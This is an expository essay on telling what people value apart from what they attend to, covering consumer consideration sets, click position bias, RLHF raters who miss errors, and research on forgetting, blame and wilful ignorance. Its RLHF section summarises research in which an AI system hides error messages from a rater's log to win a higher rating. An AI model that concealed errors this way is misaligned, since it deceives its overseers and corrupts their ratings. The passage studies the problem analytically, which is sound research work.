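Researchers can rarely send experimental letters about ordinary products, but they can observe how purchases change when prices do. In *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose?*, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) show that, under certain assumptions, these changes are enough to separate what buyers prefer from what they consider. A buyer who compares two products responds to the difference between their prices, whichever price has changed, while one who never looks at the alternative can respond only to the price of the product she already has.

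Suppose that an insurer's customers can renew their current plan or switch to a single rival plan. Some renew without looking, and the rest compare the two. With invented numbers:

| Price of current plan | Price of rival | Customers who compare | Of these, choose the rival | All customers who switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $400 | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| $400 | $300 | 20% | 70% | 14% |
| $500 | $400 | 30% | 70% | 21% |

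The observer sees only the prices and the last column. The rival is $100 cheaper in both of the last two rows, so if everyone compared, the same share would switch in both. But 21% switch when the current plan becomes more expensive, and 14% when the rival becomes cheaper. The price rise must have prompted more people to compare. The share who compare is 1.5 times as large (21 ÷ 14) when the current plan costs $500 as when the rival becomes cheaper.

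Abaluck and Adams-Prassl prove a general version of this result for small price changes:

∂ log μ / ∂p₀ = (∂s₁/∂p₀ − ∂s₀/∂p₁) ÷ s₁

Here μ is the share of customers who compare, p₀ and p₁ are the prices of the current plan and the rival, and s₀ and s₁ are the shares of customers who choose each. If everyone compares, the two terms in brackets are equal and the right-hand side is zero.

The formula shows how much the share of customers who compare changes, but not how large it is. The last column of the table would be the same if 40% of customers compared at $400 and 60% at $500, with 25% of those who compared choosing the rival at equal prices and 35% choosing it when it was $100 cheaper. In that case, most customers who compared would prefer the plan they had. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl rule out one of these accounts by assuming that everyone compares once the current plan is expensive enough.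 If the share who compare at that price is five times the share at $400, then 20% compare at $400.

In the table's example, nobody minds switching, but an observer who assumes that everyone compares will attribute the low switching rate to a preference for staying. Using the softmax rule and customers' response to the rival's price cut, this observer would calculate that the rival must be about $575 cheaper before half the customers leave.

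The method depends on price differences affecting every comparison in the same way. If customers resent a price rise more than they welcome an equal price cut, the last column could show the same pattern even if everyone compared. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl acknowledge that an observer using their method could mistake other causes of asymmetry for inattention. With several rivals the observer can partly check for this, because there are more price comparisons than unknowns (ten and five in their fullest model with four rivals).

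Equal responses also don't prove that buyers are attentive. If 20% of customers compare plans regardless of price, the share who switch rises from 10% to 14% in both cases. The method detects inattention only when price affects it, so it would miss customers who renew out of habit at any price.

### A test with known answers, and Medicare

To test the method, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl asked 149 Yale students to make 50 choices each among goods from the university bookstore. Each screen showed only some of the ten goods, at random prices, and by design a good was more likely to appear when its price was higher. Each student received the item from one of their choices, along with what was left of $25. The researchers then tried to infer from the choices alone what the students had seen and what they liked.

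A model that assumed the students had always seen all ten goods estimated their sensitivity to price at less than a third of the true figure. Expensive goods appeared more often, so students bought them more often, which made the students seem barely sensitive to price. The model's estimates also made rarely shown goods look unpopular. The researchers' own model estimated sensitivity to price at −0.196 or −0.157, depending on the estimation method, compared with a true figure of −0.173. Its estimates of how price affected which goods appeared were also close, at 0.137 or 0.133 compared with a true 0.15. Its estimates for rarely shown goods were imprecise because the choices contained little evidence about them.

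The students could not have known that the missing goods were available in that round, so by the definitions used here they were ignorant of them. The experiment supports using the method to infer which options people chose from, but it doesn't test whether the method works when people overlook options that are in front of them.

The researchers then studied Medicare Part D, a US programme in which older people choose a private insurance plan for prescription drugs. In their sample of 79,286 people, 93.7% kept their plan from the year before. An increase in the premium of a person's own plan affected switching almost three times as much as an equal change in rival plans' premiums.

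The model for this market allows for two kinds of inattention. People may renew without looking, and those who do look may consider only some of the plans.

| | Model with full consideration | Model with limited consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of getting used to a new plan | $1,224 | $287 |
| People who consider any other plan in a given year | All | 15% |
| Plans considered, on average | 11.9 | 1.97 |

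If we assume people consider every plan, the only explanation for why so few switch is that they find it very costly. If we allow that people may consider only some plans, we infer that most never looked at the alternatives, and that getting used to a new plan costs less than a quarter as much. People who did look considered about seven plans on average. They were about ten times as likely to consider a rival plan if it covered the "donut hole", a range of spending in which most plans pay nothing.

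The two models predict different results from a proposal to move people automatically to the cheapest plan and let them opt out. With full consideration, everyone would switch back and the policy would achieve nothing. With limited consideration, 96% of those moved would stay in the new plan, but the average benefit would be only $46 a year, because many would have to get used to a new plan for a small saving. If the government moved only the 24% whose savings outweighed the trouble of adjusting, they would gain $479 each. No government had tried the policy, so these predictions were untested. They also depend on insurers not changing their prices or coverage in response.

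Abaluck and Adams-Prassl use "awareness", "attention" and "consideration" to mean the same thing. In their model, a person who has never heard of a cheaper plan is identical to one who knows about it but doesn't think of it when she renews. The difference hardly matters for a policy that switches people to a cheaper plan automatically.

### Results that nobody clicks

Abaluck and Adams (2017), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, an earlier version of this work, also studied hotel choices on the travel site Expedia. On such sites, what people consider depends partly on where it appears on the page. A standard way to allow for this is the examination model:

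P(click) = P(seen) × P(wanted if seen)

Suppose a site always lists the Alma Hotel first and the Birch Hotel fifth, and 90% of users see the first result while 30% see the fifth. The Alma appeals to 20% of the people who see it and the Birch to 40%, so 18% of users click the Alma and 12% click the Birch. A system that treats every non-click as dislike will rate the Alma as more popular, although the Birch appeals to twice the share of people who see it. If the system then moves the Birch to tenth place, where only 10% of users see it, only 4% of users will click it, and it will look even less popular.

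Non-clicks can mislead the site about individual users too. Before a user visits, there is a 40% chance that she wants the Birch. If it is listed fifth and she doesn't click on it, that chance falls only to 32%, because she may well not have seen it. If the Alma is listed first and she doesn't click on it, the chance that she wants it falls from 20% to about 2%.

How much repeated visits reveal to the site depends on why she misses the fifth result. If she has a 30% chance of seeing it on each visit, the chance that she wants the Birch falls to about 2% after ten visits without a click. But if 30% of users always scroll that far and the rest never do, visits after the first add no information, and the chance stays at 32%.

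The site can correct for position by sometimes showing hotels in random order. The Birch then gets clicks from 36% of users when it comes first and 12% when it comes fifth, and the Alma from 18% and 6%. Because the order is random, differences in taste can't explain why both hotels are clicked three times as often in first place as in fifth. The site can conclude that users are three times as likely to see the first result as the fifth. In its old records, it can then count each click in fifth place as three. The Birch's 12% becomes 36%, and the site correctly ranks it above the Alma.

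As with the insurance plans, this reveals a ratio but not a level. The clicks would be the same if 60% of users saw the first result and 20% saw the fifth, and the Birch appealed to 60% of those who saw it and the Alma to 30%. The site's operators can tell that the Birch is twice as popular as the Alma, but not how many non-clicks were rejections.

The correction also assumes that position affects only whether people see a hotel. Some users may take first place as a recommendation and want the hotel more. Suppose that 90% of users see the first result and 60% see the fifth, and that the Birch appeals to 40% of those who see it first but only 20% of those who see it fifth. It again gets clicks from 36% of users in the first position and 12% in the fifth. The site would then overestimate how many people had missed the fifth result.

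In this model, a user may not see the Birch because of either ignorance or inattention. A user who never scrolls down doesn't know the hotel is on the list, while another may have it on her screen and skip over it. If half of users scroll far enough and 60% of those notice the hotel, 30% see it. A site that records what appeared on each screen can estimate the first figure directly, but it can't observe the second, because a user who noticed the Birch and didn't want it leaves the same record as one who skipped over it. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl make a similar point about search rank and eye-tracking, which are related to consideration but don't measure it.

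### Raters who let an error pass

Companies that train language models face the same problem when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters judge a model's answers, and the company trains the model to produce answers that they would rate highly. Suppose that a rater gives full marks to an answer containing a false date. She may not know the right date. She may know it but have overlooked the mistake, or she may have noticed the mistake and not minded. The chance that a rater marks the answer down is therefore:

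P(marked down) = P(knows) × P(notices if she knows) × P(minds if she notices)

If these probabilities are 0.3, 0.9 and 1, 27% of raters mark the answer down, and the same is true if they are 0.9, 0.3 and 1, or 1, 0.9 and 0.3. The company would need better-informed raters in the first case and more careful ones in the second. Most raters don't mind the error only in the third case. A company that assumes its raters catch every error will act as if the third case were always true, and will train the model as though accurate dates hardly mattered.

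*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang and colleagues, 2024), an early theoretical treatment of errors that raters can't see, analyses raters who observe only part of what an AI system does. In one example, the system installs software and the rater reads a log of the output. The system can add an instruction that hides error messages, so an empty log may conceal an error. The rater's judgment depends on how likely she thinks it is that an error was hidden.

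For example, suppose a run without errors is worth 1 to the rater and a run with an error is worth −1. If she sees the error message, she gives the run −1. If the log is empty and she thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden error, she gives the run 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. A system that makes an error can therefore raise its rating from −1 to 0.8 by hiding the message. Training on these ratings rewards the system for hiding the message, although the rater dislikes errors.

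*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) examines whether a company could correct for this by modelling what raters believe. In its opening example, a robot hand is in front of a ball, but the rater believes it has grasped the ball and approves. If the company knows what she believed, it can treat her approval as approval of grasping. Even then, her ratings don't fully determine her values, and what remains ambiguous depends on her beliefs.

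This ambiguity arises in the software example if the company knows about the rater's 10% suspicion of an error but has only her rating of 0.8 for the empty log. She may value a clean run at 1 and an error at −1, or she may value both at 0.8 because she doesn't mind errors. Her rating would be the same in both cases, so the company needs to see how she rates at least one run in which the error is visible.

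A hidden error message is a case of ignorance, because the rater cannot see it. *RLHS* (2025) argues that the problem arises more generally when raters are uncertain about what happened or what will follow. Its model gives the rater an internal state that could include where her attention is focused, so in principle the model could cover inattention too.

### How much raters miss

Raters often miss errors even when they have everything they need to find them. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) rechecked summaries that people had already labelled for factual consistency. A language model suggested possible errors and the researchers reviewed them, which raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that the original raters had labelled consistent, 128 contained inconsistencies.

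*LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports a similar gap. Language models marked errors in texts, and the marks that researchers judged correct overlapped with human raters' marks by only 24% on a strict measure and 51% on a looser one. Some of the difference may reflect disagreement about how to mark an error rather than a failure to see it.

Such gaps don't show why the raters missed the errors. An attention check comes closer to isolating inattention. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) included a check designed to be simple and visible, and offered a bonus for passing it. Only 24% of the crowdworkers passed. Lack of expertise is an unlikely reason for failing a simple check, and the workers presumably wanted the bonus. They may still have cared too little about the task to read closely, in which case their inattention reflects their attitude to the job rather than to the errors.

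*Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a qualitative study, suggests why raters who seem careful can miss errors. Fluent, well-structured answers made raters more trusting. They skimmed or looked for keywords, filled in gaps themselves, and had difficulty detecting contradictions. A rater can see that an answer contradicts itself without outside knowledge, so missing a contradiction is clearer evidence of inattention than missing a false date.

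*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares raters with different qualifications who marked errors in machine translations.

| Raters | Errors found per passage | Median time per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard raters | 0.65 | 34 seconds |
| Better-qualified raters, nearly the same procedure | 3.34 | 2.5 minutes |
| Raters using the study's own procedure | 4.66 | 6.3 minutes |

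The researchers emphasise qualifications, but the better-qualified raters also spent more than four times as long on each passage. Both groups found a little over one error per minute, so the standard raters might have found many more errors if they had worked more slowly. Or the better-qualified raters may have taken longer because they saw more to mark. To separate expertise from care, the researchers would have to give both groups the same amount of time.

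Having the same person look again is a more direct test, because her expertise stays roughly the same. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters of translations reviewed earlier marks, either their own or someone else's. Both kinds of review improved the ratings, as measured by agreement between separate groups of raters. If a rater improves on her own work without learning anything new, at least some of her first mistakes were probably lapses of attention.

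Showing raters earlier marks creates a different risk, since they may simply accept them. The researchers tested this by planting false error marks. On average, raters removed most of them, but a minority of raters often left them in place. Someone who agrees that an error is real after seeing it marked may therefore just be deferring to the mark.

*JuICE* (2026) uses a stricter procedure to find cultural and linguistic errors in language models' answers. The researchers recruited 44 native speakers in four countries to mark errors, explain each one and rate its severity. Two language models also marked errors in these answers, partly to find ones that people had missed. An error marked by a model counted only if both human raters of that answer agreed.

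If a rater confirms an error that she passed over the first time, she probably already knew enough to recognise it, unless she learned it from the model's mark. Asking her how serious the error is would then help to separate inattention from indifference, because she probably overlooked an error she calls serious but may have seen one she calls trivial and decided that it wasn't worth marking.

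## Studies of how people judge forgetting and negligence

People can only forget what they once knew, so research on forgetting deals with inattention more directly than most of the studies described so far. A woman whose friend forgets her birthday also has a personal reason to ask whether he forgot because he doesn't care.

### What people infer when someone forgets them

In *On Being Forgotten*, Ray, Gomillion and colleagues asked 56 students at a British university to keep a diary for two weeks at the start of term. Each evening the students described every time that day someone had forgotten them or something about them. They reported 461 occasions, about eight each, and nearly half involved personal details such as a name or degree subject. For each one, they rated how important they now felt to the other person, from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no change. The average was 3.73, a small but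 consistent drop (effect size 0.34 standard deviations).

The students rarely concluded that the other person didn't care. For 77% of the incidents, they blamed circumstances, such as meeting too many new people that week, or the person's generally poor memory. But even when they gave one of these excuses, they felt slightly less important, with an average rating of 3.84, reliably below 4.

Keeping the diary may have made the students take offence at things they would otherwise have ignored. To avoid this, Ray and colleagues ran an experiment in which 44 people each talked to a stranger secretly working for the researchers. The questions became increasingly personal. The participant and the stranger then wrote down what they remembered and, to the participant's surprise, had to swap pages. Half the participants received a page showing that the stranger had forgotten most of what they had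 said.

Participants whose partners forgot now thought the conversation had mattered less to their partner, and they liked the partner less. The ratings of those whose partners remembered hardly changed. The difference between the groups in rated importance had a partial η² of 0.31. Partial η² is the share of the otherwise unexplained variation that a factor accounts for, and values above 0.14 usually count as large.

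In a third experiment, 325 people read about two friends. In most versions of the story, one friend had forgotten a past conversation. Some participants also read that the forgetful friend routinely paid little attention to the other but did pay attention to other people. That is strong evidence of not caring, yet only 32% attributed the lapse to the relationship, while 49% attributed it to the forgetful friend's general character. People seem reluctant to say that someone forgot because he didn't care, even when they rate the forgotten thing as less important to him.

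A fourth experiment tested whether the closeness of the friendship matters. The 286 participants rated a friend's food preference as less important to someone who forgot it (2.96) than to someone who remembered it (4.58). The gap was about the same for casual and close friends. None of these experiments included a friend who had never learned the preference, so they don't show whether people treat forgetting as stronger evidence about someone's values than ignorance.

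A description of the research project, *The Psychology of Being Forgotten*, defends the inference by arguing that, other things being equal, people remember things better when they care about them. But other things are far from equal at the start of term, when a student who meets fifty people in a week will forget most of their names. The small drop in the diary ratings might therefore be about right or too large. The diaries don't show which, because nobody asked the people who forgot how much they cared.

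### What excuses a lapse

People may blame someone for forgetting even if they believe he cared. *Responsibility for forgetting* (Murray, Murray and colleagues, 2019) tested whether caring or stress does more to excuse a lapse. Participants read about Randy, who promises his wife he will buy ingredients for a friend's birthday cake on his way home. He gets distracted, drives past the store and arrives home after it has closed.

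In the main version of the story, Randy either thinks the cake is very important or doesn't really care about it. He has also just learned either that he will lose his job or that he probably won't get a promotion that would have paid for a holiday. In another story, he forgets to submit a travel form for a conference because his father has gone into hospital or because his brother can't come to a football game. The table shows how much each factor affected blame, measured by partial η².

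| Story | Participants | Effect of stress | Effect of caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake, early version | 281 | 0.048 | 0.033 |
| Cake, main version | 399 | 0.152 | 0.034 |
| Travel form | 387 | 0.360 | 0.003 |

Murray and colleagues found that people blamed Randy slightly less for forgetting the ingredients if he cared about them. In all three experiments, people also thought he should feel less guilty if he cared. These results are less clear-cut than the abstract, which states that caring doesn't affect judgments of responsibility. Stress had a much larger effect in the second and third experiments, though it never excused him completely.

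Murray and colleagues also asked participants to rate how much Randy cared. In the main version of the cake story, participants who had read that he cared a lot rated him about 5.8 out of 7, even though he had forgotten. So a single lapse doesn't override clear information that someone cares. Ray and colleagues' participants had little or no such information, which may be why they relied more on the lapse.

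In a later paper, *Mental control and attributions of blame for negligent wrongdoing*, Murray, Krasich and colleagues propose that people assign blame according to how much control they think the agent had over his thoughts. This time Randy thinks about the same things in both versions of the cake story, including a performance review and a presentation. In one version his mind wanders idly and he could easily bring it back, and in the other he can't stop worrying. The average blame rating was 5.66 out of 7 when his mind wandered and 4.45 when he was worrying.

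Observers may judge Randy's control partly by their own. In this experiment and a similar one with the travel form, participants who felt more in control of their own thoughts held Randy slightly more responsible, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.23. Murray, Krasich and colleagues then asked some people to describe three times when they had failed to pay attention to something important. These people rated Randy's fault and blame at 5.21 on average, compared with 5.69 among people who had described trips to the grocery store. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers added ratings of guilt and moral responsibility.

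In the experiments reported in *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation*, participants saw someone with relevant knowledge as more of a cause of an outcome than someone ignorant who had acted the same way. They also found more ways the knowledgeable person could have prevented the outcome.

*Forgetting and blame* (Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) reports seven experiments, with 6,181 participants in total, in which saying "I forgot" usually increased blame. Participants tended to think that the person could and should have prevented the failure. Forgetting reduced blame when the person had tried to remember or had a cognitive impairment.

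Suppose the commuter promises to bring a colleague the best coffee in the station and comes back with a cup from the kiosk. These results suggest that "I didn't know about the new stand" would excuse her better than "it slipped my mind". But the colleague might blame her for forgetting without concluding that she doesn't care about him, because people seem to base blame largely on whether she could have remembered. An observer therefore can't infer what she values just from how much others blame her.

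### Whether a lapse expresses what someone values

Philosophers disagree about whether people are right to infer someone's values from their lapses. In a 2005 article, Angela Smith argued that we are responsible for what we fail to notice or remember because it reflects what we judge to be important. Murray and colleagues class her view as a valuational theory, one on which people are responsible for behaviour that comes from what they value.

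The best argument for this view is that caring about someone involves noticing things about them. A father who cares about his daughter will tend to notice when she goes quiet at dinner, without having decided to watch for it. If he says that she matters more to him than anyone, but month after month he fails to notice when she is upset, it is hard to believe him. On this view, valuing her partly consists in noticing such things, so his inattention is more than evidence of his values.

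Others hold that people who care also have lapses, so a lapse alone shows little about whether someone cares. Murray and colleagues describe an example by the philosopher Chandra Sripada. Mrs Smith, who has called her grandson on his birthday in past years, is playing cards when someone mentions the date. She doesn't realize that it is his birthday, and she never calls him. Sripada holds that her lapse doesn't express who she is and that she isn't morally responsible for it.

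Tragic cases give this side its strongest support. Murray and colleagues describe a father in Texas who was taking his daughter to daycare one morning because his wife, who normally did so, had an early meeting. He forgot to drop the girl off, and she died in the hot car. Murray and colleagues note that such cases often involve a change of routine and a parent hurrying to work. If people can forget even what they care about most, caring isn't enough to prevent a lapse.

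Smith's view can allow that some lapses aren't signs of not caring. It is most convincing about long-standing patterns of inattention, while Sripada's example is a single lapse by someone who usually remembers. Single lapses are harder to judge when the observer doesn't know how the person usually behaves.

A mother promises to buy glue for her daughter's school project on the way home from work. That day she works through lunch, takes a call about her father's operation and has to collect her son early because he is ill. She drives past the shop without thinking of the glue.

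A defender of Smith's view would ask what else she remembered. She remembered her father and her son, which suggests that they mattered more to her that afternoon than the glue. But almost anyone would put a sick child first, so this is weak evidence of how much she cares about her daughter's project. Forgetting the glue would be stronger evidence if she had remembered to stop for a magazine on the same drive.

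A critic would answer that the magazine may be part of her routine, while nothing on the drive reminded her of the glue. A busy day also makes forgetting weaker evidence that she doesn't care about the project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on a busy day she would forget the glue 40% of the time if she cares and 50% if she doesn't, and that on a quiet day the figures are 5% and 30%. As in the earlier calculation in which attention depends on value, an observer who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that she cares should lower it to 44% after a lapse on the busy day and to 14% after a lapse on the quiet one.

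The daughter may not know what kind of day her mother had. Isserow, in *Situational Dependence and Blame's Arrow*, argues that deadlines and trouble at home can partly excuse people, but that observers are bad at detecting them. If the daughter assumes it was a quiet day, she will be far too sure that her mother doesn't care. If she knows only that half of her mother's days are like this one, she should put the chance that her mother cares at 36%.

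She could learn more from what her mother does after remembering. A mother who cares might go back out to another shop, while one who doesn't might say that the project can wait. In the cake story, the store has closed by the time Randy gets home, so participants can't see whether he would have gone back.

Murray and colleagues treat their results as evidence against valuational theories, since participants held Randy partly responsible even when he cared a lot about the cake. They consider the reply that his stress also reflects what he cares about, such as keeping his job, but answer that how much he cared about the cake should then have had a larger effect on participants' judgments. However, cake ingredients may be too trivial a concern to show how much values matter to blame. And even if people blame someone who cares, this doesn't show whether lapses are good evidence of not caring.

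*On the Blameworthiness of Forgetting* (2018) describes three ways to justify blaming someone for forgetting that she couldn't control. The first, a tracing account, bases the blame on an earlier choice, such as the mother's decision not to set a reminder. The daughter may therefore have grounds to blame her mother for that decision, even if her mother cares about the project. The second relaxes the requirement that a person be aware of what she is doing. The third, attributionism, which includes Smith's view, bases the blame on the attitudes that the lapse expresses.

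### Blame that teaches people what to think of

Sarin and Cushman (2024), in *One thought too few*, offer a justification for punishing negligence that doesn't depend on the agent's values. They argue that people hold others responsible simply for failing to think of something that would have made them act better. They accept that people also sometimes punish negligence because it caused harm, suggests bad character or follows from an earlier bad choice.

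Their explanation is that people know far more than they can think about at once, and what comes to mind depends partly on its value. If the mother's lapse leads to a painful conversation with her daughter, errands for the project become more important to remember. The next time she passes the shop, she is more likely to think of the glue. She couldn't have chosen to remember at the moment she forgot, but the blame can still change what she thinks of later.

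If punishment serves to teach people, it makes sense to punish negligence even when it does no harm. An earlier paper, *Why do we punish negligent behaviors?* (Sarin and Cushman, 2017), reports support from three studies for the idea that people punish negligence to change future thought and behaviour. The idea also fits the findings on stress and impairment, since blame is unlikely to improve the memory of someone who was already trying hard to remember, but those experiments didn't test it.

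On this account, the daughter can reproach her mother without believing that her mother doesn't care. But a reproach can be useful without being fair, and a phone reminder might work just as well. The account also applies better to inattention than to ignorance. If the mother had never heard about the project, blaming her might teach her to ask about schoolwork, but it couldn't teach her to recall something she didn't know.

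Even if valuable things come to mind more easily, a lapse may not be evidence of not caring, because the value that brings a thought to mind may depend on past experience in similar situations. The mother has driven this route hundreds of times without needing glue, so the shop has no particular importance for her on the way home. She could forget to stop there and still care a great deal about her daughter.

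Successful teaching makes later behaviour harder to interpret. If the mother remembers the glue next time, she may be thinking of the project or of the argument she wants to avoid. A reward-only observer would see only that she buys the glue, and might conclude that she now cares more about the project.

### Choosing not to know

An agent's ignorance is usually weak evidence of what she values, but it is stronger evidence if she could easily have found out and chose not to. In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published an experiment on such choices. Participants could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. About three quarters chose the even split.

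Other participants saw only their own payments of $6 and $5. The stranger's payments were either the same as before or swapped, so that the $6 option was better for both people. Participants could click a button to find out for free, but nearly half didn't. Among those whose $6 option left the stranger with $1, fewer than half chose the even split of $5 each.

Later experiments have found similar results. In 2023, Linh Vu and colleagues combined results from more than 6,000 participants in studies of this kind. About 40% avoided the information, and participants made generous choices about 16 percentage points less often when they could avoid the information than when they had it from the start.

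Not clicking to get the information is evidence that the participant isn't determined to be fair, because someone who was would have a good reason to click. But she may not be indifferent either. An indifferent participant has no reason to avoid the information, since she would take the $6 whatever she found out. Someone who would feel bad about leaving the stranger $1 does have a reason, because she can take the $6 more comfortably if she doesn't know.

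Charging a small fee to keep the information hidden could help separate these two participants, because the uneasy one might pay it and the indifferent one wouldn't. Without a fee, some people may also not click because they are in a hurry or don't think it matters, so not clicking is weaker evidence than paying not to know.

Observers seem to accept chosen ignorance as a partial excuse. In a 2014 experiment by Björn Bartling, Florian Engl and Roberto Weber, one person divided money with a stranger, and a third person could punish the divider. When the outcome was unfair, third parties gave less punishment to dividers who had avoided learning how their choice would affect the stranger than to those who had found out and gone ahead anyway. When the outcome was fair, they punished dividers who had avoided the information more than those who had looked. Observers therefore seem to object to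 avoiding the information in itself, but less than they object to knowingly leaving the stranger worse off.

People can also benefit from forgetting. *How Forgetting Aids Homo Ignorans* compares forgetting with deliberate ignorance and describes how memory can help people avoid responsibility, although the surest way to stay ignorant is never to take the information in. Bownds (2020) reports on large online experiments in which people could cheat in a game. Those who cheated forgot their lies more when forgetting gave them an excuse not to act responsibly later. Wanting to think well of themselves wasn't enough by itself to produce this effect.

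An observer should consider whether the agent gains from a lapse. A man who forgets both the money he owes and the money others owe him probably has a poor memory. If he forgets only the money he owes, that is evidence that he would rather not pay.
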